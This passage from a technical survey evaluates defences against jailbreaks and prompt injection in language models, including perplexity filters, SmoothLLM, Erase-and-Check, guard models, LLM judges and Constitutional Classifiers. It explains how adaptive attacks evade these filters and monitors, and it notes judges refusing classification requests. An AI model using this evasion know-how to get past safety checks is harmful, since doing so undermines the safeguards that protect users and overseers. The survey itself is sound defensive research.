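where $C$ is a count. They add one to the count of every pair, so that a pair missing from the data is improbable but not impossible. Longer sequences separated attacks from real text less well, because most of them are rare even in a trillion tokens and normal writing is full of unseen ones.

The filter slides an eight-token window along the prompt and blocks the prompt if any window's bigram perplexity reaches 38,276. This threshold is very lenient, since guessing uniformly among the vocabulary's 32,000 tokens would give a perplexity of only 32,000. It lets the filter pass 99.9% of real text. The paper calls this figure a true positive rate because it treats natural text as the positive class, so the figure doesn't measure the share of attacks caught. The rate held on a separate set of instructions, but these averaged only 30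 tokens.

Boreiko and colleagues ran five attacks on ten open models, with 300 harmful requests. GCG and a random-search attack called PRS produce gibberish unless something stops them. AutoDAN, BEAST and PAIR aim for fluent text by design. The average attack success rates were:

| Attack | No filter | Filter on, attacker unaware of it | Filter on, attacker adapts to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRS | 89% | 0% | 82% |
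| GCG | 28% | about 1% | 24% |
| AutoDAN | 22% | 16% | 19% |
| BEAST | 10% | 9% | 10% |
| PAIR | 13% | 13% | 13% |

The middle column shows the same encouraging result as in 2023, with a simple table of word-piece counts stopping both gibberish attacks. The last column shows that most of this protection disappears when the attacker knows about the filter, which lowers the success rate by only seven percentage points for PRS and four for GCG. Even when forced to produce more natural text, PRS succeeds four times as often as any attack designed for fluency.

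Results for individual models varied widely around the averages. The filter cut the success rate of the adapted PRS attack from 82% to 63% on Llama-2-7B, but only from 97% to 96% on the newer Llama-3.1-8B. Even without a filter, the attack on the newer model used fairly common bigrams, and Boreiko and colleagues suspect that Meta had trained that model to resist gibberish. If so, a perplexity filter adds least when the model has already been trained to resist the same attacks. However, all ten models are small by current standards, and none is a recent commercial system.

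A suffix can pass the filter and still be unreadable. Adapting the attack on Llama-2-7B to the bigram table lowered the prompts' median perplexity from about 784,000 to 56,000, as measured by Llama-2-7B itself in eight-token windows. The team used a threshold of 5,000 for a filter based on Llama-2's own probabilities, so that filter should catch most prompts adapted only to the bigram table. A defender therefore gains some protection by keeping the reference model secret, but loses it once the attacker identifies the model, because the team also adapted PRS to the Llama-2 filter.

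On 50 of the requests, the attack succeeded 90% of the time with no filter and 62% of the time with either the bigram or the Llama-2 filter. The median attack took $3.4 \times 10^{16}$ arithmetic operations without a filter, $5.2 \times 10^{16}$ against the bigram filter and $2.3 \times 10^{17}$ against the Llama-2 filter, almost seven times as many as with no filter. Boreiko and colleagues think this extra computation gives a false sense of security. Jain and colleagues had argued that a defence is valuable simply because it greatly increases the computation an attack needs. They are right in principle, but the amount of computation here is small. A modern data-centre chip can perform around $10^{15}$ such operations a second at its peak, so even the attack against the Llama-2 filter takes only minutes.

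A stricter threshold is more effective against the adapted attack. When the bigram filter passed only 95% of real text, the attack's success rate rarely exceeded 25% on Llama-2-7B. However, that threshold has a false positive rate of about 5%, so the example service would flag half a million harmless exchanges a day.

### What the filter is still good for

The filter still stops attackers who don't know about it, including anyone who copies a gibberish suffix from a paper. It takes the model's owner almost no extra computation, since the model already produces the token probabilities. Boreiko and colleagues note that NVIDIA recommends such a check for production systems.

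*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Google DeepMind, 2025) reports that a perplexity filter caught between 68% and 90% of email injections from an attack that generates gibberish, with a false positive rate of 1% or less on harmless emails. Twenty-token windows worked best. The filter did poorly against injections that a person could read. With the filter switched on, three attacks not adapted to it succeeded against Gemini 2.0 between 65% and 99.8% of the time, and versions adapted to it succeeded between 62% and 75% of the time. The gibberish attack was among the most successful of the unadapted ones, at 98%, which is hard to reconcile with the detection rates. The detection tests used an older Gemini, and the threshold may have been different. Whatever the reason, the filter is not enough to protect an email assistant on its own.

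A high score can also trigger a milder response than refusal. Jain and colleagues suggested passing flagged prompts to another defence, such as paraphrasing, or using the flags to look for malicious users. A false alarm then only uses some computing time or makes the answer slightly worse.

A high score is a reasonable basis for suspecting a prompt, but letting a low score clear one is riskier. Alshaalan and Rodrigues used their entropy detector to decide which prompts to send to Llama Guard, Meta's text classifier. On a stream of 17,297 prompts, about 4% of them attacks, this cut calls to one version of the classifier by 42% and to another by 34%, with no loss in overall accuracy by their measure. But every attack in that stream had an optimised suffix. A handwritten jailbreak that looks like normal text would skip the classifier, the only component that might have recognised it.

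*Broken-Token* (2025) detects encoded text by counting characters per token. Tokenisers, the programs that split text into tokens, give common strings their own tokens, so ordinary English has several characters per token, while enciphered text breaks into many short pieces. The check takes less computation than a perplexity filter because it needs only the tokeniser, not a language model. A person would also notice this kind of disguise at once, and like the perplexity filter, the check misses attacks written in fluent English.

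### Harmless text that scores high

Improbable text is often legitimate. In Alon and Kamfonas's data, the ordinary prompts with high perplexity were short phrases containing program code, mathematical expressions, misspelled English, unusual symbols or words from other languages. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* adds web addresses to this list and warns that a single threshold or window length may not suit every topic. These false alarms would affect programmers, students with maths homework, and anyone who types badly or is still learning English.

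Rejection rates are worse for some languages. Boreiko and colleagues translated their 300 harmful requests and ran them through the bigram filter, which rejected 0.3% in English, 26% in Spanish, 29% in German, 38% in French, 52% in Polish and 69% in Finnish. Because the filter measures only fluency, it would probably reject harmless sentences at similar rates. The paper describes the rates for most of the grammatically simpler languages as low, which is generous given that the filter rejected more than a third of the French requests. It rejected none in Chinese or Korean and 1% in Russian, probably because the tokeniser splits these scripts into single characters or smaller units, which form common pairs. A language's number of speakers doesn't predict its rejection rate, and the 99.9% pass rate holds only for text like the mostly English collection it is based on.

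A defender can use samples of real traffic to set separate thresholds for code, prose and each major language. This removes many false alarms, but a looser threshold for code also makes it easier for attacks to pass the filter.

When a model retrieves documents, planted passages can even have lower perplexity than genuine ones. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) tested planted passages that degrade a model's answers. In a collection of financial texts, the planted passages had an average perplexity of 11.4, compared with 20.1 for the genuine ones. A planted passage scored higher than a genuine one in only about 20% of pairs, so a filter that removed the most improbable documents would mostly have removed genuine texts and kept the attacks.

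## Rewriting, perturbing or erasing parts of the prompt

Some defences edit the prompt, or copies of it, rather than only accepting or rejecting it as a perplexity filter does. The hope is that changing a few characters will stop an attack that depends on an exact string. Most of these methods need only black-box access to the model. Two have mathematical guarantees, but only against attacks that are brittle in a particular way.

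### Rewording and retokenising

In 2023, Jain and colleagues tested paraphrasing by having ChatGPT reword each prompt before a small open model answered it. A good paraphraser preserves the meaning of an ordinary request but fails to reproduce a gibberish suffix. Paraphrasing cancelled the suffix's effect and left each model with whatever refusal training it already had. On Vicuna, GCG suffixes succeeded 79% of the time without the defence and 5% with it, the same rate as forbidden requests with no suffix. On Guanaco, the rate fell from 96% to 33%, close to the 31% for requests without a suffix. On Alpaca, it fell only from 96% to 88%, because Alpaca answered 95% of forbidden requests even without a suffix.

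Paraphrasing prompts made answers to ordinary instructions worse, lowering AlpacaEval scores by roughly 10% for Vicuna and Alpaca and 15% for Guanaco. Part of the drop probably came from ChatGPT occasionally answering an instruction instead of rewording it, after which Vicuna thanked the user for the information. The paraphrases were also limited to 100 tokens, which would cut most pasted documents short.

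An attacker can target the paraphraser too. With white-box access to one based on Llama-2, Jain and colleagues found an input that made it return a ten-token attack string unchanged. They expected this to be much harder for someone who doesn't know which paraphraser the defender uses.

Retokenisation changes the prompt less, keeping the same characters but splitting them into different tokens, so that "studying" might reach the model as "study" and "ing". Jain and colleagues did this by randomly skipping some of the merges that a tokeniser uses to build long tokens from short ones. Skipping 40% of them cut the success of GCG suffixes from 79% to 52% on Vicuna and from 95% to 52% on Guanaco, but raised it from 70% to 78% on Falcon. Retokenisation also weakened refusals, as Vicuna answered 6% of forbidden requests that had no attack suffix and 11% when they were retokenised, perhaps because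 it had learned to refuse only text split in the usual way. Its win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 54% to 48%. Both losses are large for a defence that stopped about a third of the attacks on Vicuna.

### SmoothLLM: perturbed copies and a vote

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) observed in *SmoothLLM* that GCG suffixes usually fail when about a tenth of their characters change. Their defence therefore makes $N$ copies of the prompt and randomly alters a share $q$ of the characters in each. It perturbs the whole prompt because the location of any suffix is unknown. The model answers every copy, a judge labels each answer as jailbroken or not, and the defence returns an answer from the majority.

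GCG's success rate fell from 98% on Vicuna and 51% on Llama-2 to below 1% on both when the defense used more than six copies of the prompt with randomly swapped characters. Even two copies, at $q = 10\%$, reduced it to about 14% on Vicuna and 3% on Llama-2.

Let $\alpha$ be the probability that one perturbed copy fails to jailbreak the model. If the copies are independent, the defence succeeds with probability

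$$\sum_{t=\lceil N/2\rceil}^{N}\binom{N}{t}\alpha^{t}(1-\alpha)^{N-t}.$$

The sum starts at half because SmoothLLM returns a jailbroken answer only if more than half of the copies produce one, so a tie counts as a win for the defence. Some values:

| Chance that a perturbation breaks the attack | Defence wins, 10 copies | Defence wins, 20 copies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.7 | 95% | 98% |
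| 0.5 | 62% | 59% |
| 0.3 | 15% | 5% |
| 0.1 | 0.2% | almost 0% |

Adding copies to the vote strengthens the defence when each copy has a better than even chance of resisting the attack, and weakens it when the chance is worse than even. A prompt that works on 70% of copies succeeds 85% of the time against a vote of ten, so in this case the attacker would do better against the defended model than the undefended one.

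To turn this into a guarantee, Robey and colleagues assume that the attack is *k-unstable*: it works if fewer than $k$ characters of the suffix change and always fails if $k$ or more do. Then $\alpha$ is the chance that at least $k$ of the altered characters land in the suffix. If the suffix has $a$ characters, the rest of the prompt has $b$, and the defence alters $c$ of them in all,

$$\alpha \approx 1-\sum_{j=0}^{k-1} \binom{a}{j}\binom{b}{c-j}\bigg/\binom{a+b}{c},$$

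ignoring the small chance that a swap puts back the character that was there. The average GCG prompt for Llama-2 had 168 characters, 95 of them in the suffix. With $q = 10\%$ the defence alters 16, and about nine of those hit the suffix. If $k$ is 8, $\alpha$ comes to 0.79 and ten copies win 99% of the time. If $k$ is 12, $\alpha$ is under 0.1 and they win about once in 800 attempts. A fairly small gain in sturdiness takes an attack from hopeless to nearly certain, unless the defender raises $q$ and accepts more garbled prompts.

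Real attacks don't have such a sharp breaking point. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, measured how GCG's success on Llama-2 fell as more of the suffix changed. It decayed gradually, roughly as

$$0.292\,e^{-0.376k} + 0.013,$$

and levelled off a little above 1% without reaching zero. They replace the all-or-nothing assumption with a weaker one, that the attack still works with probability at most $\varepsilon$ once $k$ characters have changed. On this curve $\varepsilon = 5\%$ requires $k = 6$. This is more honest, but $\varepsilon$ now comes from measuring particular attacks on particular models, and the calculation assumes an attacker who doesn't adapt. It gives no assurance about an attack nobody has measured. PAIR's fluent prompts, for example, needed more changes than GCG's.

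In many of these experiments, the judge counts any answer without a refusal as a jailbreak, so the vote in effect measures how often the model refuses slightly damaged versions of the prompt. A defender who had a judge that reliably recognised harmful answers could more simply run it on the one answer to the original prompt.

Damaged prompts also get worse answers. Altering 5% of the characters in each of 20 copies lowered Llama-2's accuracy on a test of everyday physical reasoning from 76.7% to 70.3%. Robey and colleagues report that a variant that answers the unaltered prompt avoids such losses on a test of instruction-following. But they describe it as returning that answer when the copies are *not* jailbroken. This is probably a mistake, because a brittle attack fails on the copies, and the variant would then return the answer to the original attack.

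### Erase-and-Check: deleting until only the request is left

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, combine deletion with a safety filter, which labels text harmful or harmless. The basic version of the defence runs the filter on the whole prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, then without its last two, and so on up to $d$ tokens. It blocks the prompt if the filter labels any of these texts harmful.

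Suppose an attacker appends a suffix $s$ to a harmful request $P$. If the suffix has at most $d$ tokens, one of the shortened versions is exactly $P$. The theorem follows at once:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\text{Erase-and-Check}(P+s)\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\big[\text{filter}(P)\big] \quad \text{for every } s \text{ with } |s|\le d,$$

where both functions return 1 for "harmful" and the average runs over harmful requests. The content of the suffix makes no difference, nor does the attacker's knowledge of the defence. No other method in this section promises as much.

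The theorem assumes that the attack is a short contiguous piece and that the filter recognises the request left after its removal. It does not cover a suffix of $d+1$ tokens. It also does not cover a story in which the forbidden question seems innocent, because no deletion leaves a plainly worded request.

The "certified" detection rates are the filter's accuracy on harmful requests with no adversarial text added. Llama-2, prompted to act as the filter, detected 92% of 520 AdvBench requests. A small trained classifier detected all 120 requests in its test set, which came from the same plainly worded collection as its training data. But erasing up to 20 tokens made a large difference to the small classifier. On its own, it missed every request that carried a 20-token suffix computed to fool it, though it had detected all of them without the suffix.

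Every shortened version of a prompt is another chance for a false alarm. At a limit of 20 tokens, the two filters still passed 97% and 98% of harmless prompts, but error rates of 2% to 3% are far above the targets companies set for live traffic.

Kumar and colleagues extend the guarantee to a block inserted anywhere in the prompt, and to single tokens scattered through it, by checking many more deletions. For a 100-token prompt and a limit of 20, checking for a block anywhere requires about 1,800 versions. Each version is another chance for a false alarm, and Llama-2's accuracy on harmless prompts dropped faster in this mode. If each check had an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, 84% of harmless prompts would trigger at least one, though the real rate is much lower because the versions overlap heavily. Checking for six scattered tokens requires about 1.3 billion versions. Even on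 short test prompts with the small classifier, checking for scattered tokens took 28 seconds per prompt.

Checking only a random 30% of the shortened versions caught over 90% of suffix attacks in a fraction of the time, but it loses the guarantee, which depends on checking every version.

### Rewrites that keep the meaning

Randomly changing characters damages harmless prompts as well as attacks. In semantic smoothing, a language model instead rewrites each copy of the prompt, for example by summarising it, translating it or correcting its spelling, and the vote works as in SmoothLLM. In *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing*, Ji, Hou and colleagues (2024) use seven kinds of rewrite and train a small network to choose among them. For attacks it tends to choose summarising, which may remove a fictional framing, and for harmless prompts it tends to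 choose spelling correction, which barely changes them.

They compared several defences on the same 50 forbidden requests. A transferred attack is a prompt that worked on the undefended model, replayed against the defended one. An adaptive attack searches against the defended model directly. On Vicuna the attack success rates and AlpacaEval scores were:

| Defence | GCG, transferred | PAIR, transferred | PAIR, adaptive | AlpacaEval |
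|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 76% | 86.9 |
| Paraphrasing | 20% | 36% | 70% | 72.2 |
| SmoothLLM (swaps) | 0% | 46% | 48% | 58.7 |
| Erase-and-Check | 0% | 10% | 28% | 62.8 |
| Semantic smoothing | 2% | 20% | 34% | 84.4 |

Paraphrasing appears to stop almost two thirds of transferred PAIR prompts, but it prevented an adaptive PAIR from succeeding on only three of 50 requests. The figures for transferred prompts overstate the effect of every defence, because the test set contains only prompts that had already succeeded once. Some of those succeeded by chance and would fail on a second try even with no defence.

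Semantic smoothing kept answer quality much better than the other methods. However, Ji and colleagues trained its selector partly on GCG and PAIR prompts, so the table shows how it handles familiar attacks. Adaptive attacks using AutoDAN, which was not in the training data, succeeded 42% of the time.

Rewriting doesn't always remove a suffix, either. In a sample of 100 GCG prompts that Vicuna paraphrased, it turned the nonsense into a readable instruction in 83. Evaluators who saw an answer and two such paraphrases picked the one that matched the answer 74% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. So some gibberish evidently has a meaning for the model, and rewriting can preserve that meaning.

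Self-denoised smoothing masks random words in several copies of a prompt, has the model fill the gaps, and takes a vote over the responses. In *Advancing the Robustness of Large Language Models through Self-Denoised Smoothing*, Ji, Hou and colleagues (2024) found that Vicuna refused every transferred GCG prompt when 30% of words were masked. Under an adaptive PAIR attack, it refused 68% of prompts, compared with 28% without the defense. The method's robustness certificate covers only attacks that replace words in classification tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive, and does not extend to jailbreaks.

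### An audit with fluent attacks

Most of these tests used computed attacks. In August 2026, Pratap and colleagues published an audit that used semantic ones. They ran six defences on six open-weight models of 14 to 35 billion parameters, with 100 jailbreak prompts from more than 40 public sources. Before looking at the results, they wrote down the assumption behind each defence and the pattern they expected if semantic attacks violated that assumption. They used the text classifier Llama Guard to classify the answers.

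The audit has 13,800 records, but far fewer independent tests. Only 600 are undefended conversations, one for each prompt on each model. Another 3,000 come from scoring the perplexity filter at five thresholds, and 6,000 are four-turn conversations for a separate defence. The attack success rates on single prompts were:

| Model | No defence | SmoothLLM | Erase-and-Check | Self-denoised | Semantic smoothing | Perplexity filter |
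|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.1 | 56% | 49% | 43% | 28% | 62.5% | 52% |
| Phi-4 | 24% | 38% | 20% | 36% | 32% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-r1 | 0% | 4% | 11% | 0% | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Gemma 4 | 0% | 0% | 4% | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| OLMo-3.1 | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 3.6 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| **Mean** | **13.33%** | **15.17%** | **13.16%** | **10.66%** | **16.00%** | **11.53%** |

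Pratap and colleagues conclude that no defence protects models consistently and that defences sometimes make models less safe. They also conclude that the failures match their predictions and that the choice of model matters more than the choice of defence.

Some of the predictions were easy to satisfy. One was that attacks on SmoothLLM would succeed at least as often as attacks on the undefended model, however many copies voted, but SmoothLLM was run only with ten copies. Another was that outcomes under self-denoising would follow the model's own behaviour, which is hard to disprove when four models refuse nearly everything.

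The prediction for Erase-and-Check was more specific, namely that the attack success rate should not change with the share of the prompt erased. The rate was 13.16% whether the defence erased up to 10%, 30% or 50%. Three independent runs would rarely agree so exactly, so the figures probably come from scoring the same answers three times. In 283 of the 1,800 records, every erased version was labelled "unsafe", and the audit counts 91 of these records as jailbreaks that the defence missed. If "unsafe" means that the filter flagged the erased version, the published algorithm would have blocked all 283, and the attack success rate would be about 8%.

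The sixth defence monitors a whole conversation. Attackers who spread a request over four turns succeeded 42.1% of the time. The monitor caught 12.1% of those successes and flagged 15.1% of the other conversations. The audit included no four-turn runs without a defence, so it can't show how much the monitor helped.

### How much of the difference is noise

Four models refused all 100 prompts without a defence, so adding one could only leave their results unchanged or make them worse. These models account for seven of the eleven cases in which the audit found attack success above the undefended rate. The means range from 2.67 points below the undefended rate to 2.67 points above it, a difference of at most 16 successes in either direction out of 600 conversations.

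A model's answers vary from run to run. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, put 876 plain harmful requests to four small open models under 20 combinations of random seed and temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is. The judge's verdict changed at least once for 18% to 28% of the requests, depending on the model. Even at temperature zero, where the model always picks the most likely token, the verdict changed for 5% to 12% of requests across five runs, partly because the judge was inconsistent. In an evaluation of encoded prompts, *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) found that only 1.0% to 4.3% of verdicts flipped across such runs, and most of the flips cancelled out.

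If one verdict in ten flips between two runs, equally often in each direction, the success rate on 100 prompts typically changes by about three percentage points, and by no more than six in 95% of cases. If one verdict in five flips, the 95% limit is about nine points. Pratap and colleagues ran each undefended prompt once. Verdicts on jailbreaks that work only some of the time may well flip more often than verdicts on Larsen's plain requests.

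Some of the audit's results also show how noisy its measurements are. Erase-and-Check and the perplexity filter can block a prompt but don't alter the text the model receives, so they can't make an attack succeed. Yet the attack success rate rose from 0% to 11% for DeepSeek under Erase-and-Check, and from 0% to 5% for Gemma under the perplexity filter. Five of the eleven increases are of this kind, and they must come from chance, the judge or some difference in set-up.

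The perplexity detector flagged none of 3,000 records, but the attack success rate on Phi-4 fell from 24% to 11% with it in place. A separate rule based on token ratios filtered 803 records, which may explain some of the fall. Treated as a result on 100 prompts, this fall is statistically stronger than the audit's main example of harm, the rise from 24% to 38% on Phi-4 under SmoothLLM ($p \approx 0.03$). Two vulnerable models and five defences give ten comparisons. If these were independent, at least one would reach $p \approx 0.03$ by chance alone about a quarter of the time.

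Still, the rise on Phi-4 is probably not all noise. Attacks succeeded 24%, 20% and 11% of the time in the three conditions that left the text alone, and 38%, 36% and 32% in the three that changed it. Pratap and colleagues suggest that altered text weakens refusals in a model that was already close to complying, much as retokenisation did with Vicuna. Voting may add to this, since it raises the success rate of any prompt that works more than half the time. The size of the effect is uncertain, and it doesn't appear on Granite, where SmoothLLM's 49% lies within the range of the unaltered conditions. Self-denoising halved Granite's rate from 56% to 28%, which is too large a change to be chance. Nobody has explained why it helped Granite but not Phi-4, which is also vulnerable.

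The audit is good evidence that these defences don't reliably stop semantic attacks, but only weak support for ranking them or concluding that they generally do harm. Its advice to choose a model that refuses well is sensible, but the zeros are little guide to how a model would fare against a determined attacker. The prompts were public, so developers may have trained their models on them, and the attackers did not adapt. In the four-turn conversations, attacks succeeded against the same four models between 5% and 76% of the time.

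### Extra model calls, and the attacks that still fail

The voting methods multiply the most expensive part of the service, which is generating answers. With the settings used above, one harmless prompt needs:

| Defence | Model calls |
|---|---|
| Paraphrasing | 1 rewrite and 1 answer |
| SmoothLLM, 10 copies | 10 answers |
| Semantic smoothing, 7 copies | 7 rewrites and 7 answers |
| Self-denoised smoothing, 7 copies | 7 rounds of gap-filling and 7 answers |
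| Erase-and-Check, suffix of up to 20 tokens | 21 filter checks and 1 answer |

Voting also requires judging every answer, and the user can't see the first word until the vote is over. A service with 10 million exchanges a day would have to generate 100 million answers to use SmoothLLM on all of them. If it used SmoothLLM only on the 1% of prompts that a perplexity filter ranked most suspicious, it would generate 9% more answers than it would without SmoothLLM.

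These methods would give the service good protection against computed suffixes that attackers haven't adapted to the defence. SmoothLLM and Erase-and-Check stop nearly all such suffixes on the models tested, and Erase-and-Check covers any suffix within its length limit if the filter recognises the request without the suffix. Fluent attacks such as PAIR succeed less often under most of these methods, but still often enough that a persistent attacker would get through. To stop the story-like prompts that people share online, a defender needs a method that responds to what the prompt asks for, whatever its wording.

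## Training a classifier to read the text

Text classifiers learn from labelled examples to recognise harmful text, including fluent attacks that a perplexity filter would miss. They range from detectors with fewer than 100 million parameters to the largest commercial models, and the small ones often detect different things than the large ones do.

### How a text classifier learns

Most text classifiers start from a language model that has already learned from a great deal of general text. The developer then continues its training on examples with a label $y$, which is 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. The classifier gives each text $x$ a probability of harm $p(x)$, and training lowers

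$$-\big[\,y\log p(x) + (1-y)\log(1-p(x))\,\big].$$

A harmful text that the classifier gives a 0.9 probability of being harmful adds 0.1 to the total cross-entropy loss, but one that it gives a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6, so training mostly corrects confident mistakes.

Perplexity does not measure harmfulness, so instructions for baking bread and for making a nerve agent get the same perplexity if they are equally fluent. A classifier can separate them. It can also flag wordings that were not among its training examples, because its underlying model represents different wordings of a request in similar ways. However, the training objective does not specify which features of the examples the classifier should use. If all the harmful examples share surface features, such as style or format, the classifier may learn to detect those instead of the harmful content.

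### Small detectors

Meta's Prompt Guard is the best-known small detector. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes its first version as trained to recognise jailbreaks and instructions hidden in third-party data. Prompt Guard 2 comes in two sizes, which Meta labels 22M and 86M (millions of parameters). Both read 512 tokens at a time, so longer documents must be split into segments.

Prompt Guard looks for attempts to override a model's rules, and a plainly worded harmful question contains no such attempt. In *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025) tested it on questions like this in eleven categories. It detected none of the questions in six categories, including chemical and nuclear weapons, and at most 20% in any other. These results are acceptable for a tool that leaves plain questions for the model to refuse, but a company that used it as a general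 harm filter would get almost no protection against such questions.

A classifier can also make the opposite error and flag a harmless request because it has the form of a jailbreak. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 detection systems. Dedicated jailbreak detectors flagged a median of 50.4% of harmless requests in jailbreak form, compared with 14.2% for general models prompted as judges. One commercial detector, Lakera Guard, caught 95.3% of the attacks but also flagged 81.9% of the harmless requests. Few ordinary users phrase requests this way, so false alarms should be much rarer on live traffic. Prompt Guard flagged 0.6% of a set of harmless prompts in *GuardrailAgent* (2026).

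Small detectors are most useful against prompt injection, where the planted text need not be about anything harmful. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested fifteen of them on the material that agents read. Two of the three test sets, AgentDojo and τ-bench, simulate agents that use tools. The third, BIPIA, consists of emails, tables and code answers with planted instructions. The first three columns give recall at a 1% false positive rate:

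| Detector | BIPIA | AgentDojo | τ-bench | Harmless AgentDojo outputs flagged at default threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 29.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 10.4% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 0.6% |
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, prompted | 8.3% | 55.3% | 78.3% | not reported |

PIGuard scores best on BIPIA but is nearly useless on AgentDojo. It does well on BIPIA because its published training data includes 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs. The data also includes 53 of the 62 attack instructions that Liu planted in τ-bench, but as short prompts instead of inside tool outputs. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs containing those 53 instructions and 55.8% of the outputs containing the other nine. It had evidently learned to recognize BIPIA inputs, and training on the attack text didn't help in a new setting. Horizon-Labs, which did best on both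 agent benchmarks, was trained on other data in the same form as agents' tool outputs.

PIGuard also gave its maximum score to a tool output containing only a notice that a password had been updated. If every alarm stopped the agent, PIGuard's default threshold would block about 60% of the harmless AgentDojo tasks. Liu recommends measuring false alarms on the agent's own tool outputs, because a detector's record on ordinary prose doesn't predict them.

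### Guard models

A guard model is usually larger, with between half a billion and 20 billion parameters, and checks text for harmful content. The original, which Meta described in *Llama Guard* (2023), takes a conversation and a written list of forbidden categories, then labels the conversation safe or unsafe. Because the list is part of the input, an operator can change it without retraining the model. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.945 on prompts from Meta's own test set but 0.626 on ToxicChat, a collection of real conversations it had not trained on.

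Newer guard models do better, though not all of them. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 guard models on English and Chinese prompts, using the majority verdict of three large models as the correct label. PolyGuard-8B had the highest overall score on prompts. It missed 9.6% of the harmful ones and flagged 9.1% of the harmless ones, a false positive rate far too high for live traffic. Meta's Llama Guard 4 erred mostly by letting harmful content through. All the guard models had trouble with enciphered text.

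The classifier's size made little difference when it judged prompts. YuFeng-XGuard's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 88.2% with 0.6 billion parameters and 88.3% with 8 billion. The larger version was better at judging the reasoning that some models write before they answer, scoring 84.3% against the smaller version's 76.6%.

Published evaluations of the same guard model can produce opposite results. Wu and colleagues found that Google's ShieldGemma flagged far too much harmless text, but Waibl and colleagues found that its smaller version caught only 18.3% of harmful requests and flagged none of 300 harmless ones. The two teams probably used different thresholds or policy wording, as well as different test prompts. Defenders should test a guard model in the exact configuration they plan to deploy.

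The best guard model in *BELLS-O*, Qwen3Guard-8B, caught 94.9% of harmful requests and flagged none of the 300 harmless ones. With so few harmless prompts, its true false positive rate could still be as high as 1.3%, and the harmful requests were undisguised. On jailbreaks that people had shared online, *GuardrailAgent* reports that Llama Guard 4 caught 54%.

### Large models as judges

A prompted judge is a general model that receives the text and a question, such as whether the text is harmful. It needs no training data. In 2025, Mariaccia and colleagues found that prompted judges outperformed every specialised product they ranked, and concluded that detecting misuse takes general ability. *BELLS-O*, which shares an author with that work, largely withdraws this conclusion for plain requests, where the best guard models now match the best judges. Judges keep an advantage on jailbreaks because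 they react less to the form of the request. GPT-5.4 caught 86.4% of jailbreaks and flagged 12.5% of harmless requests disguised in similar ways.

Making the judge more capable mainly reduces false alarms. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 14.4% of the disguised harmless requests, down from 25.6% for its predecessor, but caught about the same share of attacks. The wording of the judge's instruction can matter more than the model version. GPT-5.2 was right 93.9% of the time with a short instruction and 86.1% with a longer one written like a policy, while the longer instruction raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy from 74.5% to 84.5%. A defender therefore has to tune the instruction for each judge and check it again after every update.

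*GuardReasoner* (2025) reports that commercial models used as judges often rejected the classification request because it contained harmful text. Conversely, Mariaccia and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered up to 30% of the prompts it had separately labelled harmful, and Mistral Large answered more than half. Because a model may answer prompts it can recognise as harmful, even a second call to the same model, asking only for a verdict, can add protection.

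Judges are slow and usually expensive. Kramár and colleagues note that a judge as capable as the model it guards could double the cost of the service. On the short prompts in *BELLS-O*, GPT-5.2 took about a second per prompt and cost $0.49 per thousand, or $4,900 a day for a service that handles 10 million a day. Qwen3Guard-8B, an open model, took 0.19 seconds. For the same volume, it cost about $1,300 a day when it handled prompts one at a time and about $40 when it handled them in large batches.

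### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

A general guard model covers harms ranging from insults to weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) instead trained classifiers for a narrow domain where a single universal jailbreak could do great damage. They began with a "constitution", a list of rules in plain English that names forbidden topics, such as obtaining restricted chemicals, and permitted ones, such as school chemistry and common medicines.

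The team then used the rules to manufacture training data:

1. A model without refusal training wrote questions and answers for every category, harmful and harmless.
2. Another model removed any accidental refusals.
3. Software translated and reworded the examples and put some of them into known jailbreak styles, so that the classifier would learn to recognise the content in many forms.
4. The team added a pool of ordinary harmless conversations from contractors.

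When a new threat appears, the team can add a rule and generate more data, without waiting for real attacks to collect.

The permitted half matters as much as the forbidden half. Adding its data to a training set that already included ordinary conversations improved robustness by more than 40%. Without that data, a classifier gives high scores to text about both nerve agents and school chemistry, so a threshold high enough to allow the school chemistry also lets attacks through.

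One classifier read the prompt and another read only the answer. The output classifier had to judge unfinished text, because users see an answer while the model is still writing it. Its training therefore compared the label $y$ of the whole answer with a prediction $p_t$ made after each token $t$, and minimised

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}-\big[\,y\log p_t+(1-y)\log(1-p_t)\,\big],$$

plus a term for ordinary next-token prediction. If $p_t$ crosses the threshold, the answer stops. The tokens already on the screen can't be taken back, so a late alarm is partly a failure. In a test with 10,000 attacks, the output classifier stopped the answer too late in 117.

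The published results come from several versions. An estimated 183 active testers spent more than 3,000 hours attacking a prototype, and none found a universal jailbreak. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so its robustness is weak evidence of how well a usable system would resist attack. A later version, trained only on chemical weapons, cut the success rate of automated attacks from 86% to 4.4%. It raised the refusal rate on production traffic by 0.38 percentage points and increased computation by 23.7%. The team measured refusals on 5,000 conversations, so the increase amounts to about 19 of them. An improved version for the broader set of weapons refused about 1.74% of traffic.

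Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* mentions one universal jailbreak from a bug bounty. This was probably a later contest than the one with the prototype.

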